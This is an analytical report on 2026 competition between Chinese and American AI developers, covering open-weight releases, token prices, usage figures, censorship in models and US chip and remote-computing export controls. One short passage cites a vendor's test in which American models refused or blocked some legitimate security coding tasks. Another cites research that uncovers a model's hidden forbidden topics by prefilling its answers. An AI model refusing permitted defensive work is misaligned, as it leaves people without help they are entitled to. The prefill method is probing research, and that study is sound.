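Private American developers come closer to competing with the Chinese start-ups in open-weight models. Reflection AI wants to be the leading American developer of advanced open-weight models and agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The start-up Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo followed in December, but in general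 ability it was still about three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

### Why openness may not last

Several of the reasons for publishing weights get weaker as a company succeeds. A well-known developer needs less free publicity, and one with enough chips can serve its customers itself. It may then lose income when customers run the model elsewhere. Alibaba has a famous model family and a large cloud business, which may help explain why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

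Training costs push start-ups the same way. A frontier open-weight model costs an estimated $200 million to train, so its developer has to earn a good deal from each release before the next one replaces it. Other companies could sell access to Moonshot's earlier Kimi models without owing Moonshot anything. Interconnected links the stricter K3 licence to this problem and to Moonshot's plans to become a public company. Shareholders may accept free releases as long as they bring in customers, but are likely to object if cloud companies make most of the money.

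Meta's experience suggests that Chinese companies could also close their models to stop rivals from building on them. Beijing might force them to do so if it adopts its proposed export controls.

Most Chinese start-ups still lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants their models, and a company that closed its models would risk losing users to a rival that kept publishing weights. Moonshot could also earn more without closing its models, by tightening its licence again or selling each model for longer before publishing the weights. It has barely lengthened that delay so far, from eleven days for K3 to twelve for K3.1 Pro.

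## Whether the rivalry lowers prices

AI became much cheaper in 2026, and Chinese open-weight models were probably one of the causes. The case is strongest for small and mid-range American models, which have close Chinese substitutes. For the most expensive models, competition between OpenAI and Anthropic explains the price cuts at least as well.

### How open weights push prices down

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but it has no training costs to recover. If it charges much more than the model costs to run, another host can offer the same model for less. In July 2026, The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

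Customers can also switch to outside hosts when a developer raises its price. In August, DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's output price to $0.66 or $1.32, depending on the time of day. The hosting company Doubleword lists the same model at $0.18, although it mainly sells slower processing for non-urgent work and has limited capacity for immediate answers.

Hosts don't always undercut the developer. Doubleword charges $3.96 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's stronger model, V4 Pro, which is the same as DeepSeek's own peak price. Competition requires several companies with the right hardware and permission to sell the model. Both are hard to get for Kimi K3, which needs dozens of linked chips and has a licence that requires most resellers to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

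Developers of closed models face pressure once an open-weight model can do the same work, because business customers switch easily. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate spending management company Ramp, says that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another when a new model comes out (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This is consistent with closed models losing their price premium as open-weight models catch up, but customers may simply prefer the newest model.

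### Prices from July to December 2026

The steepest cut came on 30 July, when OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's cheapest model, would cost 80% less and GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, 20% less. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Luna's price fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6 to $1.20 per million written, while Terra's fell from $2.50 to $2 and from $15 to $12. OpenAI left the price of Sol, its flagship at the time, at $5 and $30.

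Suppose a company has a model read 10 million tokens of documents in a month and write 2 million tokens of summaries. With Luna, that cost $22 before the price cut (10 × $1 plus 2 × $6) and $4.40 after it. With Terra, the cost fell from $55 to $44. With Kimi K3, which IT之家 lists at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same job cost $60, over a third more than Terra's reduced price. A Chinese open-weight model is therefore not always cheaper per token.

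DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 Pro model and later raised it. In April, the model was listed at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. In May, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% discount, which set off a price war in China, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. By the end of June, DeepSeek was planning a surcharge for busy hours, and in mid-August it raised prices at all hours. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026) gives the new V4 Pro price as $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times, up from $0.87.

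For V4 Pro, the rise mostly cancelled the earlier discount, since the new peak price for output is only 14% above April's. V4 Flash had cost $0.28 since April, so its new peak price of $1.32 is more than four times its April price. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 Coordinated Universal Time on weekdays. Those are office hours in Beijing but evening or night across the United States, so Americans who use DeepSeek during their working day pay the lower price.

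Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI at first. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 in September but abandoned the plan. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus line by 20% in September.

OpenAI soon cut more prices. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported a cut to Sol on 22 August. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). By then, Sol was a mid-priced model because GPT-6 Astra had replaced it as the flagship. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

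These are the costs of the example job, 10 million tokens read and 2 million written:

| Model line | Mid-July 2026 | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $22 (GPT-5.6) | $2 (GPT-6, December) |
| OpenAI Terra | $55 (GPT-5.6) | $20 (GPT-6.1, December) |
| OpenAI Sol | $110 (GPT-5.6) | $40 (GPT-6.2, December) |
| Anthropic Claude Fable | $200 (Fable 5) | $160 (Fable 5.2, November) |
| Moonshot Kimi | $60 (K3) | $40 (K3.1 Pro, October) |
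| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.96 | $3.52 off-peak, $7.04 peak (September) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.09 | $10.56 off-peak, $21.12 peak (September) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Sol now cost the same per token. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose weights are private, would cost $24 for the job, so whether a model's weights are open does not reliably predict its price, even among Chinese models.

The fall in prices looks smaller when measured from 2025 models. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down several of these, including GPT-5 mini, which would do the example job for $6.50. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra, which would cost $20. Terra is a better model, and GPT-6 Luna may be good enough at $2, but nobody will be able to keep using GPT-5 mini. By contrast, outside hosts can keep selling an old open-weight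 model for as long as people want it.

OpenAI's monthly subscribers have gained less than companies that pay by the token. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) notes that the November cut did not apply to ChatGPT subscriptions. In July, OpenAI let subscribers use more of Luna and Terra before reaching their limits. But from 31 December, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex will share one allowance, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink*.

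### Price per task

Artificial Analysis calculates what models cost per task in its tests. In July, the average was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Economist. K3 cost about a third as much as Fable, close to the ratio of their token prices. It cost about 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model, though the example job was only ten times as expensive at K3's token prices. K3 probably used more than twice as many tokens per task as DeepSeek's model.

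The cost per task can also fall much more than the price per token. OpenAI charged 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, but it reported that the cost per task fell by more than two-thirds on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or from a 60% cut in the price of cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed and stored.

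OpenAI also estimated that Astra's tasks cost 5% as much as those of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored lower on the same test. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells Astra and chose to publicise this test. Fable 5.2 scores about three points higher than Astra on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

Whether the cheapest American model costs less than the cheapest Chinese one has changed more than once. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's figures to compare Luna with a new version of V4 Flash released just after OpenAI's July price cut. V4 Flash scored one index point lower and cost 60% less per task. Two weeks later, DeepSeek raised its prices. If both models kept using the same number of tokens, in the proportions of the example job, V4 Flash would have been about 28% cheaper than Luna off-peak and 44% more expensive at peak hours.

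OpenAI more than halved its price again in September with GPT-6 Luna. The example job costs $2 on Luna, less than DeepSeek charges for it on V4 Flash at any hour. At Doubleword's rates, though, the same job on V4 Flash costs $1.26, so the cheapest way to run the Chinese model may be through a company other than its developer.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than most companies' bills. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents by the autumn of 2026. Yet CNA reported in July that the cost of completing a task was rising, because developers were replacing flat subscriptions with charges for use. When customers are charged for use, every task adds to the bill, and agents can use a great many tokens on a single task.

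Companies have started to control this spending. Businesses in Ramp's data spent 42% more on tokens in July than in June, but spending rose only 1.5% in August and September while use kept growing, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. Kharazian gives falling prices as one reason. Companies have also set budgets for employees and sent simpler requests to cheaper models. Spending then rose 8.9% in the month to 23 October.

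### Did Chinese models cause the cuts?

The timing suggests that competition from Chinese models led OpenAI to cut Luna's price. The cut came two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and only three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch and that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI.

But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at lower prices before K3 came out. On 14 July, he wrote that Sol already cost half as much as Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be happy to charge a quarter as much, according to Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* reports that, in the days before the July cut, American rivals Google and Anthropic had also released two cheap Gemini models and the stronger Claude Opus 5, respectively, with Opus 5 launched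 at its predecessor's price.

This doesn't rule out the Chinese models as a cause, because they were already putting pressure on prices before K3. DeepSeek had announced its discount in May and GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the dates are consistent with both explanations.

In July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and left Sol's price unchanged. The largest cut was in the part of the market where DeepSeek sold very cheap models. Before the cut, the example job cost $22 with Luna and $1.96 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. But Google was also selling cheap models to the same customers, so the pattern shows where competition was strongest but not which competitor mattered most.

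OpenAI attributes the price cuts to efficiency. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own software cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if those gains were separate and both applied fully to Luna, they would lower its running cost by only about 30%. A saving of that size could cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, so it may have saved more. If not, it must have accepted a smaller profit or a loss on each token.

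OpenAI may have cut prices to win more business. Its *Building abundant intelligence* argues that cheaper AI attracts more use, which brings in revenue for the next generation of models. A company might follow that strategy without any Chinese competitors, though it is more urgent when customers can switch to a rival.

Customers were already complaining about their bills in the spring. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Such complaints are another possible cause of the cuts, but they are not entirely separate from competition, because customers have more bargaining power when they can move to a cheaper model. One executive in the same article said some open models were just as good.

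Competition between American companies better explains the later price cuts for top models. OpenAI's token prices for Astra matched Anthropic's for Fable both before and after those cuts. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI's November cut as a move against Anthropic just before Anthropic's initial public offering. Chinese pressure may also have contributed, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1's general ability by early November.

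Prices were also falling before K3 and OpenAI's July cut. Ramp tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens, and its average peaked at $1.22 in late February. By 20 October, it was about $0.59, 35% lower than at the end of June. That puts the June figure at about $0.91, already a quarter below the peak. Part of the drop may not reflect lower list prices. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that agents reuse a lot of cached text, which providers charge much less for.

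Another index, from the research company Silicon Data, fell 54% between late May and late October, from $2.07 to less than $1. It covers a changing mix of models, so it falls when customers move to cheaper ones even if no seller changes its prices. It therefore includes what customers save by switching to Chinese models. Ramp's index leaves Chinese models out, so it is the better test of whether American developers charge less.

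Morningstar's estimate implies that the price of a fixed level of performance halved about every four months from the end of 2024. At that pace, prices would have dropped by more than half between May and October even if nothing unusual had happened in July. Still, the trend can't show how prices would have changed without Chinese competition, because DeepSeek released R1 at the start of that period.

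Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. Cheaper hardware therefore does not explain the fall, which Phillips attributes to both open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

To separate the two, a study would have to follow many closed models and compare those that gained a close open-weight rival with those that didn't. The nearest published work seems to be *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which measured how US government bond yields moved around model releases. The responses to open and closed releases differed by 0.27 to 0.30 percentage points, so investors evidently expected them to have different economic effects. But bond yields cannot show what Luna would have cost without DeepSeek.

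Luna's July price cut is the one most likely to have been caused by Chinese competition, because it was much larger than the efficiency gains OpenAI reported and Luna had very cheap Chinese rivals. At the top of the market, American developers can still charge much more. Open models processed more than half of the text passing through the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

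The rivalry can also push prices up. DeepSeek said it raised its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that demand exceeded its computing power. American chip controls make such shortages worse. The controls have also encouraged more efficient designs, but the shortages offset at least some of the savings from them.

### Are Chinese companies selling below cost?

Some American commentators accuse China of dumping, or selling abroad below cost to drive competitors out of business. Shao and Graylin reject the charge, arguing that Chinese models are cheap because the chip shortage forced developers to make them efficient, and that overseas cloud companies pay much of the cost of running them.

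Outside hosts' prices support part of this reply. A host that sells V4 Flash for $0.18 has no obvious reason to lose money on DeepSeek's behalf, so the model probably costs less than that to run. DeepSeek's earlier price of $0.28 therefore does not look like dumping if only running costs count, although the host could be taking a loss to attract its own customers.

It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek recovers the cost of training. Other companies that host its models don't pay for training, so their prices can't settle the question. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's standard is to recover its costs, according to *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's accounts to check this claim. Beijing's subsidies for using AI also make the true cost harder to determine.

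Dumping normally pays only if the seller can raise prices after its rivals leave the market. Publishing the weights makes it hard to raise prices later, because any host can keep selling access to the old model cheaply. DeepSeek did raise its prices in August, but its American rivals were still in business and cutting their own prices.

American developers also sell AI for less than its full cost. IT之家 reports that OpenAI loses money on its subscriptions and lost tens of billions of dollars in 2025. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at the rate of the first half of 2026. If investors stopped covering such losses, both companies would have to raise prices or spend less. Open-weight models already released would limit how much the two companies could charge, since hosts would need to recover only the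 cost of running those models.

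## Who can actually use the models

To use an AI model, a person needs permission, money, suitable hardware, the skill to set it up, and a model that works in their language and on their topic. Missing any one of these can shut them out. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, it gave almost everyone permission to run the model free of charge, but very few people had the hardware. People can use ChatGPT with only a phone and no technical skill, but OpenAI decides which countries it serves.

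### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI stores each in about four bits, or half a byte, which would total 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because the storage format also needs scaling factors and some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Two common sizes are 80 GB and 141 GB:

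- 1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, so at least 20 of the smaller chips
- 1,560 ÷ 141 = 11.1, so at least 12 of the larger ones

In practice the number is higher, because the chips must also hold the text they are processing and usually come in servers of eight. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes K3 running on two such servers. Together they have 2,256 GB of memory, which leaves about 700 GB for everything except the weights. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, which makes sense for a company with many customers.

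Setting up the machines also takes skill. Most of the official instructions were written for newer Nvidia chips, so the user wrote up what had worked and what had failed on older ones.

Renting machines to run K3 is possible but expensive. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on machines that rent for $64 an hour at its "spot" rate, a discount for spare machines that the provider can usually take back at short notice. Thirty days of continuous use would cost about $46,000. Moonshot's API charges $60 for K3 to read 10 million tokens and write 2 million, so renting saves money only for an organisation that processes about that many tokens every hour, or more than 3,000 a second. A hospital might still pay extra to keep its records private, but most people who want K3 will use it through a host.

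Smaller models are much easier to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has about 30 billion parameters, so at four bits each it needs about 15 GB, which fits on one high-end gaming card. It also did fairly well with users. In the Arena rankings that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce from December 2025, it scored about 60 points below the top open-weight model's 1442. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the top model's answer less than 60% of the time. The difference is probably larger on long programming jobs, which Arena's votes don't test well.

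### Tokens, downloads and people

Chinese models process most of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that served more than five million developers in December 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). In the week of 23–29 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 252 trillion tokens, 100 trillion of them through a single DeepSeek model. The seven Chinese models in its top ten accounted for 65.8% of the total and the three American ones for 7.3%, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026).

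The article's headline exaggerates the lead of Chinese models by putting their use at nine times that of foreign models. The comparison covers only the top ten models. The rest handled 27% of the tokens, and if all of them were American, the ratio would be about two to one.

The widely repeated figure of 61% for the Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens needs similar care. The legal publication National Law Review gives it for mid-2026, but the same number had circulated in February, when it covered only the ten most popular models. According to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*, Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of those ten models' 8.7 trillion tokens. Those Chinese models had about 44% of the platform's full 12.1 trillion. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which analysed a year of OpenRouter data, found that the Chinese share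 had grown to nearly two-thirds by July, so 61% is plausible for mid-2026. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so most of the Chinese lead came from paid use.

OpenRouter, however, is a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that its data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, privately run copies and consumer apps. Journal du Net suspects that OpenAI has never led the ranking because most of its customers buy directly from it. American models also do better on OpenRouter when ranked by spending. In coding, which accounts for 16.2% of all spending on the platform, non-Chinese models hold seven of the top ten places.

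The leader is very different when counting people instead of tokens. OpenAI says it serves 1.2 billion users a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If each user asked ChatGPT 20 questions a week and each exchange took 1,000 tokens, together they would use 24 trillion tokens a week, less than a tenth of OpenRouter's weekly total. If OpenRouter still had five million developers, each would use an average of about 50 million tokens a week, as much as 2,500 of these hypothetical ChatGPT users.

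Agents account for much of the difference. An agent that repairs a program may read the same files dozens of times, and each reading adds to the count. According to ITC.ua, programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. Token counts therefore show which models developers choose for heavy automated work, where a low price matters a lot, but are a poor guide to which models students or shopkeepers use.

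| Measure | Who leads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, late November 2026 | Chinese models, with at least 65.8% | Direct sales, chatbots and private copies |
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, United States 15.8% | Closed models, and whether anyone used the download |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | Chinese base models, 63% | Adaptations that nobody published |
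| Weekly users, late 2026 | ChatGPT, 1.2 billion | How much each person uses it |
| Businesses paying, among Ramp's customers, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Free use, and firms outside Ramp |

Downloads are the hardest of these to interpret, because one company's servers may download the same small model thousands of times, while a host may download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million people. China's lead was also narrow, and two-thirds of downloads in that period were of models by developers who were neither Chinese nor American. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have since passed a billion downloads and that about 40% of new adapted models are based on them. The 40% figure is more informative because somebody had to work on each of those models, but it doesn't show how many people use the adapted models.

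### Who has taken up Chinese models

Businesses that adopt Chinese models mostly want to save money on routine work. An American entrepreneur quoted anonymously in The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* saved $400,000 a year by using Qwen instead of closed models, and said most applications did not need cutting-edge abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes larger companies using cheap models for summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keeping expensive ones for the hardest problems.

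The investor Martin Casado estimates that about 80% of start-ups that use open models use Chinese ones, ITC.ua reports. The estimate excludes start-ups that use only closed models, so the 80% does not apply to all start-ups. Most of those using Chinese models could have bought an American model, but the Chinese models cost them less, and open weights gave them more control.

Companies can face legal and commercial obstacles to using a Chinese model even when its licence is generous. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, told The Star that some clients might be uncomfortable with a Chinese model and that the US government might one day sanction Alibaba. The National Law Review warns that companies subject to American export controls can break the law by how they use a Chinese model. A small firm without a specialist lawyer may decide that the saving isn't worth the risk.

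Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists engage with Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. A mention may mean only, though, that the researchers compared their own system with Qwen, for example. Open weights matter more to universities than to most companies, because scientists can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. Hosted models allow little of this, even for laboratories that can afford them.

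American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues attribute this to lawyers' caution and conclude that patents understate the commercial use of Chinese models. Delay could be another reason, since patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its first filing and the Chinese models became popular only recently.

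National AI projects use open weights to avoid training a model from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, moved to a Qwen3 base, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, according to the National Law Review. American models are also the base for more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model.

SEA-LION shows how open weights can help people in poorer countries who couldn't train or host a large model themselves. A well-funded team in Singapore adapts a model for Indonesian or Vietnamese, and a small company in Jakarta can use the result. Closed models also handle many languages, but only their developers decide which ones to improve. Users of less common languages often pay more, because models tend to split text in those languages into more tokens than equivalent English text.

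In Africa, DeepSeek's free chatbot may matter more than its model weights. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people there used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The app is free and requires neither a bank card nor hardware capable of running the model. But DeepSeek hosts the chatbot and could withdraw access or start charging. Microsoft's estimate also doesn't show whether DeepSeek lets people do anything they couldn't have done with a free American chatbot.

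### Where a service stops at the border

American companies restrict who can use their hosted models. OpenAI does not support China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, among other countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from places it does not serve. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore can lose access. Foreign customers in supported countries can also lose access, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

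China also keeps foreign services out. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to follow "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. A person in Shanghai who wants to use ChatGPT therefore faces restrictions from both OpenAI and the Chinese government.

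People can avoid many of these restrictions by using open-weight models. Chinese programmers who cannot buy the best American hosted models can still use American open ones, and many do. Similarly, when Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, Italian companies could still run the model on their own machines. People in countries that American companies don't serve can use an open-weight model through any host that accepts them, or run a small one themselves.

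### Subjects a model avoids

People who have access to a model may still be unable to use it for their work. American models often block requests related to hacking, including some from people who defend computer systems. In Moonshot's 80-task coding test, which includes some security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13 others. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards stopped ten. Moonshot designed the test and sells a competing model, so these rates may not be typical, and most programmers would see far fewer refusals.

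Chinese models have a different weakness. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models it tested. CAISI chose the questions and is part of a government that competes with China, but the result is consistent with what Chinese law requires of developers. This bias matters a great deal to a journalist or a historian of modern China, but hardly at all to a factory that uses a model to check parts for defects.

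Some of this censorship comes from a filter on DeepSeek's website that deletes answers, so it disappears when someone else hosts the weights. The rest comes from training and stays in the weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. It called the result R1 1776 and reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores barely changed.

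Retraining does not always remove the censorship completely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that a model avoids by writing the start of its answer and letting it continue with a list of them. They tested two versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. One, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, showed signs of Chinese censorship even though the underlying model was American. The other, Perplexity's smaller version of R1 1776, answered freely at full precision. But a compressed copy, with its weights stored in fewer bits, again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions. People with modest hardware usually run compressed copies, so they are the most likely to encounter censorship that Perplexity thought it had removed.

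## American controls on foreign use of chips and models

The United States controls foreign use of its AI mainly by restricting chips. In November 2026, it extended the chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In June 2026, it had briefly used export law to stop foreigners from using two models on Anthropic's own servers. The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. The June order did little to slow them, and it cut off American and foreign customers from both models.

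The main legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences to export items with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licence applications.

| Level | Control in early December 2026 | Legal form | Who feels it besides China |
|---|---|---|---|
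| Chips | Licence for advanced chips going to listed countries, or to Chinese companies anywhere | Published regulations | Buyers in Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf |
| Rented computing | Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set amount | Interim rule of November 2026 | Data-centre operators worldwide |
| Model weights | No rule written specifically for weights | A 2025 rule, never enforced and now rescinded | Nobody at present |
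| Hosted use | No standing rule; the June order is no longer in force | Unpublished letters | In June, every user of two Anthropic models |

### Chips

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also required a licence for chips going to any company based in China, wherever the company bought them. A Chinese developer could therefore no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

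In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on easier terms for some countries than for others. Countries that accepted American security conditions would have been able to get large clusters of chips and the best American models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

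The announcement also seemed to let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips again. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that these subsidiaries still needed licences, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips had been exported by then. The guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had.

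American policy on direct sales to China has been just as unsteady. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier controls, to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. By July the department had reversed itself and sales resumed. The National Law Review found no public document recording the change.

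In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the more powerful H200. BIS now decides licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The conditions are still strict. Exporters must confirm that no banned organisation will use the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

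The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and replaced its worldwide licence requirement for chips with a narrower one. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which chip exports need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with banned users. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

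### Rented computing

A company that rents computing power sends its code and data to someone else's data centre and gets the results back, without owning the chips. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

Chinese companies took advantage of this. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. One operator, the Singapore-based Megaspeed, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

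The Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

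The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for a chip's computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 units each. Separate data centres count as one if they are networked to share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings.

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, 750 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁷. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so training it on 750 H100s would take roughly 19 months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to serve a fair number of foreign customers, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

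The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. Suppose a Malaysian data centre operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change of use needs a licence, even if the original sale was legal.

An exporter also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters must therefore obtain information about a data centre's customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use.

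One exemption covers systems used only to rank or recommend products and content. A Chinese company can still rent American chips to choose which videos to show people, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover chatbots or video generators, because they create new content.

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after that, they may face "future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend a good deal on how many it approves.

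### Does BIS have the power to do this?

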